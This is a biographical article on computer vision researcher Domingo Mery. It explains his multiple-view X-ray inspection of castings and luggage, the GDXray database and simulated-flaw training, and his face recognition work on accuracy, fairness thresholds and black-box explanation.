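# Domingo Mery: computer vision professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile

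## Training in Peru and Germany, to 2001

Domingo Mery is a full professor of computer science at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (UC) in Santiago. He works in computer vision, which uses computers to extract information from images, such as what an object is or where it is. He is known mainly for his work on the automatic inspection of X-ray images, first of metal castings and later of luggage as well. Since the 2010s he has also published on face recognition.

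### X-ray testing and face recognition

X-ray testing means using X-rays to look inside an object for flaws or hidden items without damaging it. The object sits between an X-ray source and a detector. Thick or dense material absorbs more of the beam, so the detector records a shadow picture without depth, in which everything along a ray's path overlaps. A gas bubble inside a metal part lets slightly more radiation through than the solid metal around it and leaves a faint patch in the picture, but a faint patch can also come from the shape of the part or from noise.

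A face recognition system gives a pair of face images a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the faces are. In face verification, the system checks whether two images show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. In face identification, it searches a database of known faces for the person in an unidentified image. Both tasks require someone to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. The system accepts strangers who look alike if the threshold is too low, and turns away people who are who they say they are if it is too high.

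The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly declares a match. Even a low rate can be a problem in identification, because one search involves so many comparisons. At a rate of one in 10,000, checking a face against a million strangers would produce about 100 wrong matches.

X-ray testing has much the same trade-off. A program sensitive enough to catch every faint flaw will also flag a lot of sound metal. In his doctoral work, Mery tried to avoid that trade-off for aluminium castings.

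### From Peru to Berlin

Mery earned his first degree, in electronic engineering, at the Universidad Nacional de Ingeniería in Peru in 1989. The date comes from the author's note to his article *Procesando más allá de lo visible* ("Processing beyond the visible"), in a magazine of the University of Chile's computer science department. He continued his studies in Germany. On his professional home page, he lists a diploma in electrical engineering from the Technical University of Karlsruhe in 1992, which he equates with a master's degree, and a doctorate with distinction from the Technical University of Berlin in 2000. He held doctoral scholarships from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD).

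In Berlin he was a research scientist at the university's Institute for Measurement and Automation Technology. He collaborated there with YXLON X-Ray International, a German maker of industrial X-ray equipment.

Mery's home page gives 2000 as the year of his doctorate, while the magazine gives 2001. The faculty profile *Domingo Mery*, from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, also gives 2000, but it repeats most of the home page's sentences, so the two count as one source. The thesis was published as a book in German: Mery (2001), *Automated Flaw Detection in Castings from Digital Radioscopic Image Sequences*, from the Berlin publisher Verlag Dr. Köster. German universities generally require doctoral candidates to publish their theses, and the book often appears some months after the examination. Most likely, Mery received the degree in 2000 and the magazine used the year of the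 book.

### Why one X-ray image is not enough

A casting is a part made by pouring molten metal into a mould. The metal shrinks as it cools, and a cavity forms inside where no more liquid can flow in to fill the gap. Gas and slag also cause flaws. These flaws may not show on the surface, but they can make wheels and steering gears unsafe, so the review *Automatische Gussfehlererkennung* (2001) stated that manufacturers must check every part.

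In *Automatic Multiple View Inspection using Geometrical Tracking and Feature Analysis*, a later paper on the same problem, Carrasco and Mery (2011) cited research that put the effectiveness of human inspection at 80% at most. They attributed this limit to fatigue and monotony, among other things. Inspection is also difficult for a computer because the signal from a flaw is only slightly stronger than the background noise, so a program that detects the real flaws also produces false alarms (Pizarro, Mery and colleagues, 2007, *Robust automated multiple view inspection*).

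In the 1990s, car makers already had automatic systems that computed, from each X-ray image of a part, a reference image of the part without flaws, and then looked for large differences between the two. An engineer had to build each reference by fitting a filter by hand to the part's shape as seen from that angle. Mery and Filbert (2001), in *Method for automatically detecting casting defects in a test piece*, listed the problems with this approach. A part usually needs X-raying in about 20 positions, each with its own filter, and setting the filters for a very complex part could take up to four weeks. The filters were useless for parts of any other shape, and a filter no longer fitted if the part slipped a little in the machine. The systems also treated each image separately, although the same flaw should appear in several of them.

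That document is a patent application. YXLON filed the original at the European Patent Office on 5 February 2000, naming Mery and Dieter Filbert, an engineering professor in Berlin, as the inventors.

### Following a flaw from view to view

Mery and Filbert based the method on how human inspectors work. An inspector turns the part in the X-ray machine and watches the screen. A real flaw moves with the part, so the eye can follow it whatever the part's shape. Mery and Filbert wanted a computer to mark everything suspicious in each image, then keep only what it could follow from one image to the next. This is an early form of multiple-view analysis, which compares images of an object from several angles to tell real flaws from false alarms.

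They had tried it twice before, in 1999 conference papers. One version kept only the candidates that traced an ellipse through the sequence, as a point on a rotating part should, but this was not robust. The other used the geometry of pairs of images, which was slow and in some cases gave no defined answer for three or more images. The patented version adds geometric relations that cover three and four images directly.

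The method first requires calibration. The engineer measures the machine and works out where any point inside the part will appear in the image. For a flat detector this is a linear relation, $\lambda x = PX$, where $X$ is the point in the part, $x$ is its projection, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $P$ is a matrix. The computer recalculates $P$ for each position of the part, using the position supplied by the device that holds and turns it. The detector in these machines was curved and distorted the image towards the corners, so Mery and Filbert added a correction. They then took a sequence of images, turning the part by, for example, 5° between images.

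**Finding candidates.** The computer smooths each image to suppress noise and marks the edges, the places where brightness changes sharply. Where edges enclose a region, it measures five things and keeps the region as a candidate if all five fall within limits:

- the area $A$, between 15 and 550 pixels
- the roundness, $4\pi A/L^2$ with $L$ the length of the boundary, above 0.2 (a perfect circle has 1)
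- the average brightness, below 250 on a scale where 255 is white
- the average steepness of the brightness change at the boundary, above 1
- the contrast with the surroundings, above 0.1

These are loose limits, and deliberately so. A false alarm can still go out later, whereas a flaw that the computer misses in too many images is lost. The same settings serve for every angle and for parts of any shape, which is the main gain over the older systems. (The English text of the application at one point has the filter depend on the part's structure. That is a slip in translation: Mery and Filbert (2001), in *Verfahren zur automatischen Gussfehlererkennung in einem Prüfling*, the German original, wrote *unabhängig*, "independent".)

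**Matching two images.** Next the computer compares each candidate with the candidates in the following three images. It links two of them only if they pass three tests. The first is geometric. A spot in one image could come from any point along a single ray through the part, and seen from another angle that ray is a line, called the epipolar line. If the two spots are the same flaw, the second must lie on the line, or in practice within 0.75 mm of it. Written out, the condition is

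$$\frac{|x_q^{\top} F x_p|}{\sqrt{\ell_x^2+\ell_y^2}} < 0.75 \text{ mm}$$

where $x_p$ and $x_q$ are the centres of the two spots, $F$ is a matrix that follows from the calibration, and $\ell = F x_p$ is the line. The two candidates must also resemble each other in the five measurements. Finally, the point in space where the two rays meet must lie inside the part, which for a wheel Mery and Filbert simplified to a cylinder 470 mm across and 200 mm high. Any candidate without a partner goes out as a false alarm. Looking three images ahead, and not just one, means that a flaw can vanish from an image or two without breaking the chain.

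Matching spots in two images determine where the spot must appear in a third. The computer calculates that position and accepts a candidate only if it lies within 0.9 mm of it. It then repeats the step for a fourth image. Noise can easily match by chance in two images but is much less likely to do so in four. Mery and Filbert stopped at four because, in their experience, requiring a fifth could reject real flaws. The computer merges chains of matched spots that share members into longer ones.

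As a last check, the computer uses each surviving chain to estimate the flaw's position in space, then projects that position back into the images where the first step had missed the flaw. It cuts a small window around the spot in every image and averages the windows, so random noise tends to cancel and a real flaw stays visible. If the average has enough contrast, the computer rejects the casting.

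### What the tests found

Mery and Filbert tested the method on 14 real X-ray sequences of an aluminium wheel. The wheel had no flaws in seven of them. In the other seven, its flaws were holes of 2.0 to 7.5 mm that the experimenters had drilled where they knew detection was hard.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidates after the first step | 4,381 |
| False alarms among them | 4,310 (98.4%) |
| Appearances of real flaws caught in the first step | 71 of 84 (84.5%) |
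| Real flaws found after tracking | all |

The first step alone is unusable for inspection because it produces about 300 false alarms per sequence. Tracking makes it usable; Mery and Filbert reported that the later steps removed the false alarms and kept every real flaw. The 13 missed appearances did not affect the result because each flaw was still detected in enough other images.

They also ran a harder test with simulated flaws. Using the physics of X-ray absorption, they added an artificial round bubble to ten images of a real wheel, overlapping an edge of the wheel's structure. They repeated this for 24 positions and sizes from 1.5 to 7.5 mm. The method produced no false alarms at any size, and it found every bubble of 2.5 mm or more and over 95% of those from 2.1 mm up. It missed very small bubbles exactly on an edge because the bubble's outline merged with the wheel's and never closed.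 A finer edge detector would have caught more of these but also produced more false alarms.

These are very good results on a narrow test. The test used only one type of wheel, and a drilled hole probably has a cleaner outline than a natural shrinkage cavity, which matters for a method that begins by looking for closed outlines. Mery and Filbert had also set the limits for the first step by trial and error, so some of the success may come from fitting the settings to this wheel. They called the results preliminary and the equipment a laboratory prototype.

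Calibration was the weak point in a factory. In the patent application they wrote that an engineer could calibrate the system once, as long as neither the machine nor the camera moved afterward. By 2007 Pizarro, Mery and colleagues gave a less optimistic account, writing that vibration upsets the calibration and that someone must redo it periodically. In much of his later work on castings, Mery tries to do without calibration.

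YXLON's Canadian patent application lapsed for administrative reasons, after the company left an official letter unanswered in 2003 and missed a maintenance fee in January 2004. Mery and Filbert (2002) had already described the same two steps in *Automated flaw detection in aluminum castings*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics and Automation* that December. They again tested the method on real wheels with known defects and on real images with artificial flaws added. In the abstract they claim "good discrimination from false alarms", which is more modest than the perfect results in the patent application.

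### Santiago, 2001

Mery had left Berlin by the time the journal article came out. In 2001 he held a research post in the computer engineering department of the University of Santiago, Chile, and the article lists that department as his affiliation. He later became a professor at UC, which is a separate institution.

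## Professor in Santiago: X-ray inspection and other applied research, since the early 2000s

Mery was at the University of Santiago in 2001 and chaired UC's computer science department from 2005 to 2009, so he must have moved to UC in between. He gives no date for the move on his home page, but UC's publication list begins in 2004, which suggests that he was there by then. In November 2012 he signed his magazine article as a full professor, the post he still holds.

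After a visit to the University of Notre Dame, he was director of research and innovation at UC's School of Engineering from 2015 to 2018. The faculty profile *Domingo Mery* still lists him as "Associate Dean for Research and Innovation", but this is out of date, since his home page and a newer university profile, *Domingo Arturo Mery*, both give 2018 as the end of the job. The faculty profile also calls him director, so the two titles probably refer to the same job. That profile and an older postgraduate one, *Domingo Arturo Mery Quiroz*, also list him as a councillor of the engineering school. He does not mention this on his home page, so he may no longer be one.

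Mery was local co-chair of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), one of the main conferences in the field, when Santiago hosted it in December 2015. He had helped run the Pacific-Rim Symposium on Image and Video Technology (PSIVT) in 2007, 2009 and 2011.

### Finding objects in luggage

At UC, Mery extended his X-ray work from castings to luggage, where there was more left to automate. His *X-Ray Testing by Computer Vision* (2013) described automatic systems for castings as very effective, while people still checked bags. Human screeners are only about 80% to 90% accurate even under the best conditions, according to *Detection of threat objects in baggage inspection with X-ray images* (Saavedra, Banerjee and Mery, 2020). *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, a survey by Akcay and Breckon (2020), noted that screeners do markedly worse when a laptop is left in the bag, because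 its dense components hide whatever overlaps with them.

In an X-ray of a wheel, the computer looks for anything that should not be there. But a bag has no correct set of contents, so the computer has to recognise particular objects, which may lie at any angle under other things. A razor blade, for example, is easy to recognise from the front, but edge-on it appears as a thin line.

Multiple-view analysis works here much as it does in castings, except that the computer tracks anything resembling the target from view to view, rather than anything resembling a flaw. Mery's group X-rayed a pen case in 90 positions and trained a program to recognise paper clips, springs and razor blades in it. The group also made sequences of four, six and eight images of single objects, and tried active vision, in which the computer chooses the next viewing angle.

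Akcay and Breckon concluded that using several views generally improves detection by both people and computers but requires more computation. They gave a precision of 95.7% for one family of methods that matches features between views, meaning that about one in 23 detections was false.

Multiple views did not catch on for castings, however. In 2021 Mery wrote that manufacturers rarely used them.

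### GDXray

Progress on either problem required X-ray images, which are harder to obtain than ordinary photographs because they require expensive equipment. In 2015 Mery's group, with colleagues at three other Chilean universities and the German materials institute BAM, published GDXray, a free database for research and teaching. They believed it was the first public database of digital images for X-ray testing (Mery, Riffo and colleagues, *GDXray*, 2015). The "G" stands for GRIMA, the Spanish abbreviation for Mery's Machine Intelligence Group.

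| Group | Series | Images | Main contents |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Castings | 67 | 2,727 | Aluminium wheels and other car parts |
| Welds | 3 | 88 | Weld images from BAM |
| Baggage | 77 | 8,150 | Backpacks, pen cases, wallets; weapons on their own |
| Nature | 13 | 8,290 | Salmon fillets, fruit, wood |
| Settings | 7 | 152 | Objects for calibrating the equipment |
| Total | 167 | 19,407 | |

Most of the series come with annotations, usually the coordinates of a box around each flaw or object, so researchers can train a program on the images and check its answers. One series has 72 images of a wheel, turned by 5° each time, with 226 marked flaws and the calibration matrix for every image. Another shows a knife turned through a full circle in steps of 1°. There are also 600 images of a backpack containing handguns, razor blades and shuriken (throwing stars), and separate images of each weapon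 for training.

The total overstates how much material the database holds. Of the 8,290 images in the nature group, 7,697 are 10-by-10-pixel pieces of salmon fillet images, which Mery's team used to train a program to tell fish bones from flesh. Many of the other images show the same few objects from different angles.

Akcay and Breckon found the GDXray luggage images too simple to train a system for real checkpoints. They reported an accuracy of 96.3% on GDXray for deep learning and 94.7% for methods using sparse representation, which describes an image as a combination of a few stored examples. On SIXray, a collection of over a million images from subway stations, the best system had a mean average precision of only 0.439. The measures and tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a high score on GDXray is weak evidence that a system can handle a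 crowded bag.

Mery wrote in 2021 that GDXray was still the only public database of X-ray images of castings, and that other researchers and companies kept their images private.

### Training on flaws that do not exist

In deep learning, a neural network learns from examples which patterns to look for, so engineers no longer have to design them. Deep learning did not immediately outperform older methods in X-ray testing. In *Automatic Defect Recognition in X-Ray Testing Using Computer Vision* (2017), Mery and Arteta compared 24 methods on about 47,500 small crops from X-ray images of car parts, with and without flaws. The best method used a simple description of texture, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, followed by a standard linear classifier. It found 94% of the real flaws (recall), and 97% of the crops it flagged contained flaws (precision).

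Classifying cropped patches is easier than finding a flaw in a whole image, and networks that can do the latter need thousands of examples. Real flaws are scarce, and few people can mark them. Mery (2021) pointed out in *Aluminum Casting Inspection using Deep Object Detection Methods and Simulated Ellipsoidal Defects* that it is very easy to find people who can spot a cat in a photograph, but few can identify a flaw in an X-ray image of a casting, and their time is expensive. Researchers also tended to take images of the same few flaws from many angles and split them between the training and test sets, so a network could score well by memorizing those flaws.

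Mery's answer was to train on simulated flaws only and test on real ones only. He had added artificial bubbles to X-ray images since his time in Berlin, but to test a method and not to train one. The physics is simple. Where a ray crosses metal of thickness $z$, the brightness of the pixel is

$$I = A\varphi_0 e^{-\mu z} + B$$

where $\varphi_0$ is the strength of the incoming beam, $\mu$ measures how strongly the metal absorbs X-rays, and $A$ and $B$ are constants of the equipment. If the ray also crosses a bubble of thickness $d$, it meets only $z-d$ of metal. Putting that into the equation gives the new brightness:

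$$I' = (I-B)e^{\mu d} + B$$

The calculation no longer depends on the thickness of the metal, so the computer can add a simulated bubble to any real X-ray image without a model of the part. It places an ellipsoid inside the casting, calculates how far the ray for each pixel travels through it, and brightens the pixel accordingly. Because the flaw's position is already known, the computer can also draw the box around it without anyone marking it by hand.

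Mery's 2020 paper *Aluminum Casting Inspection Using Deep Learning* compared such ellipsoids with flaws made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The ellipsoids worked better, so Mery used them alone in 2021. From the 72 images of the GDXray wheel, he cut 7,200 windows without real flaws and added about 80,000 simulated flaws. He tested the detectors on 720 windows from the same wheel that contained about 650 real flaws.

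The best detectors were versions of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). A YOLO network divides the image into a grid and, in a single pass, predicts a set of possible boxes for each cell, each with a probability that it contains a flaw. Older methods slide a small window over the image and classify every position separately, which is slow. Mery included two of his own sliding-window methods as baselines, Xnet (the network from 2020) and CLP-SVM (which uses features he had designed by hand in 2003).

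| Detector | Average precision | Recall | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv5s | 0.90 | 97.5% | 85.1% | 0.011 s |
| RetinaNet | 0.65 | 60.2% | 73.6% | 0.056 s |
| Xnet | 0.52 | 63.1% | 62.7% | 1.2 s |
| EfficientDet | 0.51 | 75.0% | 48.9% | 0.033 s |
| CLP-SVM | 0.15 | 31.9% | 30.3% | 15 s |

Average precision summarizes the trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms across all of a detector's settings, and a perfect score is 1. YOLOv5s took two and a half hours to train and could check 90 images per second.

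The score of 0.90 depends on how much the detector's box must overlap the correct box to count as finding a flaw. Researchers usually require at least half, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Mery required only a quarter, and at one half the score for YOLOv5s falls to 0.32. He has a good reason for the lower threshold, since some of the flaws are only 16 pixels across and an error of a couple of pixels greatly reduces the overlap. In the examples he shows, the detector's boxes are also more accurate than the hand-drawn ones. A rough position is enough for a factory that only needs to know whether a wheel is flawed.

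A more serious limit is that training and testing used the same wheel, so the test flaws were new to the network but the metal around them was familiar. (Overlapping windows must also have counted many of the 650 flaws more than once, since the 72 images have only 226 marked flaws.) When Mery tested the trained detector on images of a second type of wheel, it missed every real flaw. After training on 37 images of that wheel, it scored 0.88. A detector trained on both wheels scored 0.88 on the first and 0.87 on the second, but Mery still recommended a separate detector for each type of part, since any new part would require retraining anyway.

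This loses an advantage of the Berlin method, which did not depend on the part's shape. But each new part takes only two and a half hours of computer time, whereas engineers once spent weeks on filters, and a detector that works on single images needs no calibration.

### From bubbles to handguns

The same idea works for luggage, because absorption adds up along a ray. If one image shows a harmless bag and another shows a handgun alone, the computer can combine them into an image of the bag with the handgun inside. Mery, Kaminetzky and colleagues (2022), in *Target Detection by Target Simulation in X-ray Testing*, wrote each image $X_i$ as $ce^{-\mu_i x_i}+b$, with $x_i$ the thickness of the material and $b$ and $c$ constants set by the darkest and brightest values in the image. The combined image is then

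$$Y = c\,\bar{X}_1\bar{X}_2 + b, \qquad \bar{X}_i = \frac{X_i-b}{c}$$

The computer rescales the two images, multiplies them pixel by pixel and scales the result back. To X-ray a weapon on its own, the group put it in a ball of expanded polystyrene, which holds it at any angle and hardly shows up in the X-ray. The computer can then paste the weapon's image into an X-ray of a bag, in as many places and positions as the training requires.

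Saavedra and colleagues had used this kind of superimposition in 2020, together with a GAN, to produce many simulated images for training luggage detectors. The 2022 paper used one procedure for luggage, castings and welds. Mery and colleagues also devised a new way to simulate irregular flaws such as cracks, by joining short lines in random directions and blurring them. Trained on simulated targets and tested on real ones, the detectors reached an average precision of 0.91 for castings, 0.88 for luggage and 0.60 for welds. The result for welds was the weakest even though the group considered the new cracks more lifelike than ellipsoids, so simulated flaws that look realistic to people may not be what makes training effective.

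Like earlier work on GDXray, the luggage result is limited because its bags are simpler than those at an airport. The scores are also several years old, and YOLOv5 came out in June 2020, so they don't show what current detectors can do.

### The textbook and the database today

Mery collected the methods in a textbook, *Computer Vision for X-Ray Testing*, which Springer published in 2015. He wrote the second edition with his former doctoral student Christian Pieringer (Mery and Pieringer, 2021). It added deep learning, simulation and dual-energy images, which use two X-ray energies to help tell materials apart. The book has nine chapters and 456 pages, and covers topics from the geometry of several views to applications in factories, airports and food processing. Readers can run the examples on GDXray with Xvis, a free Matlab toolbox, for the first edition and PyXvis, a free Python library,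 for the second.

The database has grown since 2015 and is now called GDXray+. GRIMA's *GDXray+* page offers more than 21,100 images, free for research and teaching. Mery and Pieringer give the total as 23,189 in their textbook, and an outside catalogue, Dataset Ninja's *GDXray+ Dataset*, lists 20,966.

Mery still lists X-ray testing first among his research areas, but the newest X-ray inspection papers on his *Publications* page, which runs to 2024, are from 2022. One of them, written with Alejandro Kaminetzky, is about simulating luggage images from three-dimensional models.

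### Food, stars and skin

Mery has also applied his methods in other fields, usually as one of several authors. He worked with food scientists on judging the quality of potato chips and French fries from images, and on *sopaipillas*, a Chilean fried pastry. In astronomy, he co-wrote a 2023 paper on distinguishing the slight dimming of a star when a planet crosses it from signals with other causes, and other papers on classifying pulsating stars. He was the ninth of ten authors of a 2024 systematic review in *npj Digital Medicine* that pooled the results of existing studies to compare AI with clinicians at diagnosing skin cancer. In 2022, he and several of the same colleagues compared deep learning models for recognising skin lesions.

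### Prizes

Most of Mery's honours are for X-ray papers, and four come from *Insight*, the journal of the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing. He won its Ron Halmshaw Award, for the best paper of the year on industrial radiography, for 2005, 2012 and 2017. He also received the John Grimwade Medal, for the best paper in the journal on any subject, for 2013. His home page does not name the winning papers, but the university lists only one paper by him in *Insight* for 2017, on recognising objects from several X-ray views, so that is very likely the winner. There are two candidates for 2005, both on castings.

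He also won the best paper award at the 2003 Pan-American Conference on Non-Destructive Testing in Rio de Janeiro, and the prize for best paper presentation at PSIVT 2015 in Auckland. His paper in the main programme at PSIVT was on recognising objects in luggage with sparse representations. UC gave him its Excellence in Teaching Award in 2020. His courses include image processing, pattern recognition and computer vision.

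## Research on faces: recognition, accuracy, fairness and explanation, 2014 to 2025

Mery visited the University of Notre Dame in Indiana from 2014 to 2015. Two computer science professors, Kevin Bowyer and Patrick Flynn, directed its biometrics research group, according to the university's *Kevin Bowyer to receive IEEE Computer Society Technical Achievement Award*. Biometrics is the recognition of people by physical traits such as the face or the iris. Both professors became regular co-authors with Mery, and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2025 paper with Bowyer on face recognition in grayscale. In 2014 Mery also won a prize for a paper on soft biometrics, which are visible traits, such as hair or glasses, that help describe a person but are not enough on their own to identify them. He has held editorial posts at two IEEE biometrics journals.

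Mery was working on faces before the visit, as Exaly's *Domingo Mery publication by citations* includes a face recognition paper from 2011. His publications suggest that he moved into face research gradually and continued to use some of his earlier methods. In 2015, he published papers that used adaptive sparse representation to recognise both facial attributes (with Bowyer) and objects in luggage.

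### Recognising a face from its patches

The technique works on small patches cut from random places in a face. The computer first cuts many patches from photographs of everyone in the database, then does the same with the new photograph. For each new patch $y$, it picks out the stored patches most like it from every person, makes them the columns of a matrix $D$, and looks for weights $x$ such that

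$$y \approx Dx, \qquad \text{with almost all entries of } x \text{ equal to } 0$$

It then checks whose patches reproduce $y$ with the smallest error. That person gets one vote, and the computer picks the person with the most votes. The method is "adaptive" because the computer builds a new $D$ for every patch. To recognise an attribute such as a smile, it chooses between "smiling" and "not smiling" instead of between people.

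Voting helps when something covers part of the face. Sunglasses spoil the patches around the eyes, but votes from the cheek and mouth patches can outnumber theirs. Blur and low resolution are harder because they affect every patch at once, and the stored portrait is usually much sharper than the security camera image. Mery and Heinsohn published a version for blurred faces in 2015 and, with two more co-authors, one for low-quality images in 2019. Mery also worked with Flynn and others on surveillance video, a survey of research on low-quality images, and a comparison of methods for low-resolution faces.

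By 2019 neural networks had overtaken this approach, and Mery was using them too. *Graph Representation for Face Analysis in Image Collections* (Mery and Valdes, 2019) used ArcFace, a network by other researchers that turns each face into a list of 512 numbers. The similarity score for two faces is calculated by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Mery and Valdes set the decision threshold at 0.4.

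### Measuring accuracy

Researchers usually judge an algorithm by the accuracy reported in its publication. *On accuracy estimation and comparison of results in biometric research* (Mery, Zhao and Bowyer, 2016) showed that comparing algorithms this way is unreliable. Two papers may use the same images but rarely use the same protocol, meaning the rules for choosing training and test images and for scoring the answers. Mery, Zhao and Bowyer varied the protocol for face recognition, expression recognition and gender classification, and found that the estimated accuracy on a single dataset could change enormously. They recommended ways of testing that would make results comparable. They had already addressed the problem in a workshop paper, *On accuracy estimation in face biometric problems* (2015).

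A more recent test shows how much a network's results depend on the choice of measure. Groß, Heindorf and Terhörst (2025), in *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach*, ran ArcFace and another network, MagFace, on three public datasets. On Adience, which has everyday photographs with varied lighting and poses, ArcFace had an accuracy of 99.991%. But with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in 1,000, it rejected 3.87% of the pairs that showed the same person, a measure called the false non-match rate. The table gives this rate for all three datasets.

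| Dataset | Network | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adience | ArcFace | 3.87% | 3.40% | 4.24% |
| Adience | MagFace | 3.55% | 3.36% | 3.64% |
| ColorFeret | ArcFace | 2.99% | 2.99% | 3.09% |
| ColorFeret | MagFace | 2.85% | 2.79% | 3.03% |
| LFW | ArcFace | 2.56% | 2.58% | 2.43% |
| LFW | MagFace | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.03% |

Women fare slightly worse than men on two of the datasets and slightly better on LFW, a collection of web photographs, mainly of public figures. These results are for freely available networks. Commercial systems face stricter tests. In *FRTE Demographics*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compares airport entry photographs with good portraits at a false match rate of one in 100,000. Patrick Grother, in slides about searching a database of 12 million police photographs, attributed high scores between supposedly different people to twins,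 siblings and labelling mistakes, where one person appears under two identities. So the technology is now very accurate on good photographs, and the remaining problems are mostly with poor images, close relatives and differences between groups.

### Classrooms and photo albums

In 2019 Mery, Mackenney and Villalobos published a system that takes attendance in a crowded classroom using a smartphone camera. The system only has to search the class list, which is a very small database for face identification. Even so, if 80 students are in the picture, comparing each face with every other student on the list takes 6,320 comparisons, so a false match rate of one in 1,000 would produce about six wrong matches. Keeping only the best match for each face would remove many of them. Missed students are probably the bigger problem, because the faces at the back are small and partly hidden.

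The system also raises a question of consent. A photograph of the room captures everyone, including students who object, and students can't easily refuse a lecturer who will grade them. A teacher who wanted real consent would have to offer another way to register attendance, such as a paper list.

Mery and Valdes also used faces to map how people relate to each other. For each pair of people in a photo collection, their program measures how often they appear together, how close their faces are, whether they look towards each other, whether their expressions match and how happy they look. It averages the five measures and draws a graph in which closely connected people are near each other. For 639 photographs of a wedding that Mery and Valdes had attended, the graph placed the bride and groom at the centre and many couples and relatives side by side. The program also labelled the bride's parents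 angry, which may have been a mistake by the expression classifier.

To help protect the privacy of people at the wedding, Mery and Valdes drew the graph with artificial faces and published only the attributes and number lists, not the photographs. But the number lists are also biometric data, and Groß and colleagues point out that others can infer gender, age or ethnicity from them. The other collections included pictures of teenage volleyball players from the photo site Flickr. Mery published a paper on the ethical challenges of face analysis the same year and later applied face recognition to historical archives.

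### Fairer thresholds without asking for race

Engineers usually set one similarity threshold for everyone, chosen to give a certain false match rate across a mixed population. But two different people from the same group get higher similarity scores in some groups than in others, so the false match rate within one group can be several times the average. In police work, a false match can lead to an arrest. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) cited three wrongful arrests involving face recognition that were reported in the United States in 2020, all of African American men.

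One remedy is to give each group its own threshold. Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020) did this in *Face Recognition* and reported smaller gaps and better overall accuracy. But this requires knowing each person's group. Villalobos, Mery and Bowyer (2022) pointed out in *Fair Face Verification by Using Non-Sensitive Soft-Biometric Attributes* that either users must state their race and gender or the system must infer them, and that someone has to decide which races to include.

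They proposed using appearance instead. Their system predicts 38 yes-or-no attributes from the image, covering things like hairstyle, accessories and the geometry of the face, and uses them to select the threshold. They tried two ways of doing this. Clustering puts faces with similar attributes in the same group, while a decision tree sorts them through a series of yes-or-no questions. In outline, each group $k$ then gets a threshold $\tau_k$ that satisfies

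$$\text{FMR}_k(\tau_k) = \alpha$$

where FMR is the false match rate and $\alpha$ is the same target for every group. The similarity scores stay as they were, and so does the network; only the score that counts as a match changes.

Villalobos and colleagues tested this on the Balanced Faces in the Wild dataset, which covers four ethnic groups and two genders, with 100 people in each of the eight combinations. Their method reduced the differences between these combinations twice as effectively as separate thresholds for men and women. In some cases it did better than separate thresholds for each race.

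That is an impressive result for a method that doesn't use information about race, but if gender thresholds barely help, a method that works "twice as effectively" could still leave a large gap. The choice of fairness measure also matters. Suppose one group has a false match rate of one in 10,000 and another has one in 100,000. The system would seem almost perfectly fair on a measure based on the difference between the rates, which is 0.00009, but a measure based on their ratio would show a tenfold disparity. Howard and colleagues examined a measure of each kind on 126 algorithms and found both hard to interpret.

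It is also unclear how non-sensitive the attributes are. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) noted that hairstyle depends heavily on gender and ethnicity. The method probably works partly because the attributes carry some of the same information as the labels they replace. It avoids the list of races and doesn't ask people to declare a race, but the system can still treat people differently according to traits that correlate with race.

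With any method of this kind, raising the threshold for a group also means more wrong rejections within it. The attributes come from MAAD-Face, which is built on an older collection known to have wrong identity labels, according to *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023). Wu and Bowyer later argued in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that equal numbers of people and images do not guarantee a fair test.

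Other researchers have pursued the same idea. *FairCal*, from the research institute Mila, describes another method that needs no sensitive labels or retraining, and reports better results than methods that use the labels. Kurz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition*, tried to explain the gender gap through combinations of 40 non-demographic traits. Linghu, Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, found that even the best networks still produce different score distributions for different groups, so the underlying problem remains.

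### Which parts of a face produced the match

Face verification systems give a similarity score without explaining it. Most methods for explaining the score need access to the inside of the network, which companies rarely give. Mery worked on black-box explanation, which needs only the ability to put images in and read scores out. He published one method for face verification with Bernardita Morris in 2022. *True Black-Box Explanation in Facial Analysis* (Mery, 2022) extended it the same year with MinPlus, which works for any system that gives an image a score.

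The idea is to hide or reveal one part of the face at a time and see how the score changes. Let $X$ be the image, $f(X)$ its similarity to a second face, and $G_{ij}$ a soft round spot centred on the point $(i,j)$, equal to 1 in the middle and fading to 0. To hide the part of the face under the spot, the computer multiplies the image by $1-G_{ij}$, pixel by pixel, which darkens that area. The fall in the score is the value of the map at that point:

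$$H^-_0(i,j) = f(X) - f\big(X \odot (1-G_{ij})\big)$$

The computer moves the spot across the image on a grid and repeats the calculation. It also does the reverse, starting from a black image and revealing only the area under the spot. The more the score rises, the more that part contributes on its own.

Single spots can miss parts that matter together. If both eyes carry the same information, hiding one may barely change the score. So the computer also hides parts cumulatively. It finds the spot that lowers the score most, leaves it dark, searches for the next one, and continues until the changes become small or it reaches a set number of steps. It does the same for revealing. This gives four maps, $H^-_0$, $H^-_1$, $H^+_0$ and $H^+_1$. The computer averages them, smooths the result to fill in the points between grid positions, and calls the smoothed map $D$. Finally it stretches the values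 to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{MinPlus} = \frac{D-D_{\min}}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}$$

This is displayed in colour over the face as a heat map. Mery's method with Morris rescaled each of the four maps before averaging them, so a map with tiny changes counted as much as one with large changes. MinPlus keeps the maps' original proportions.

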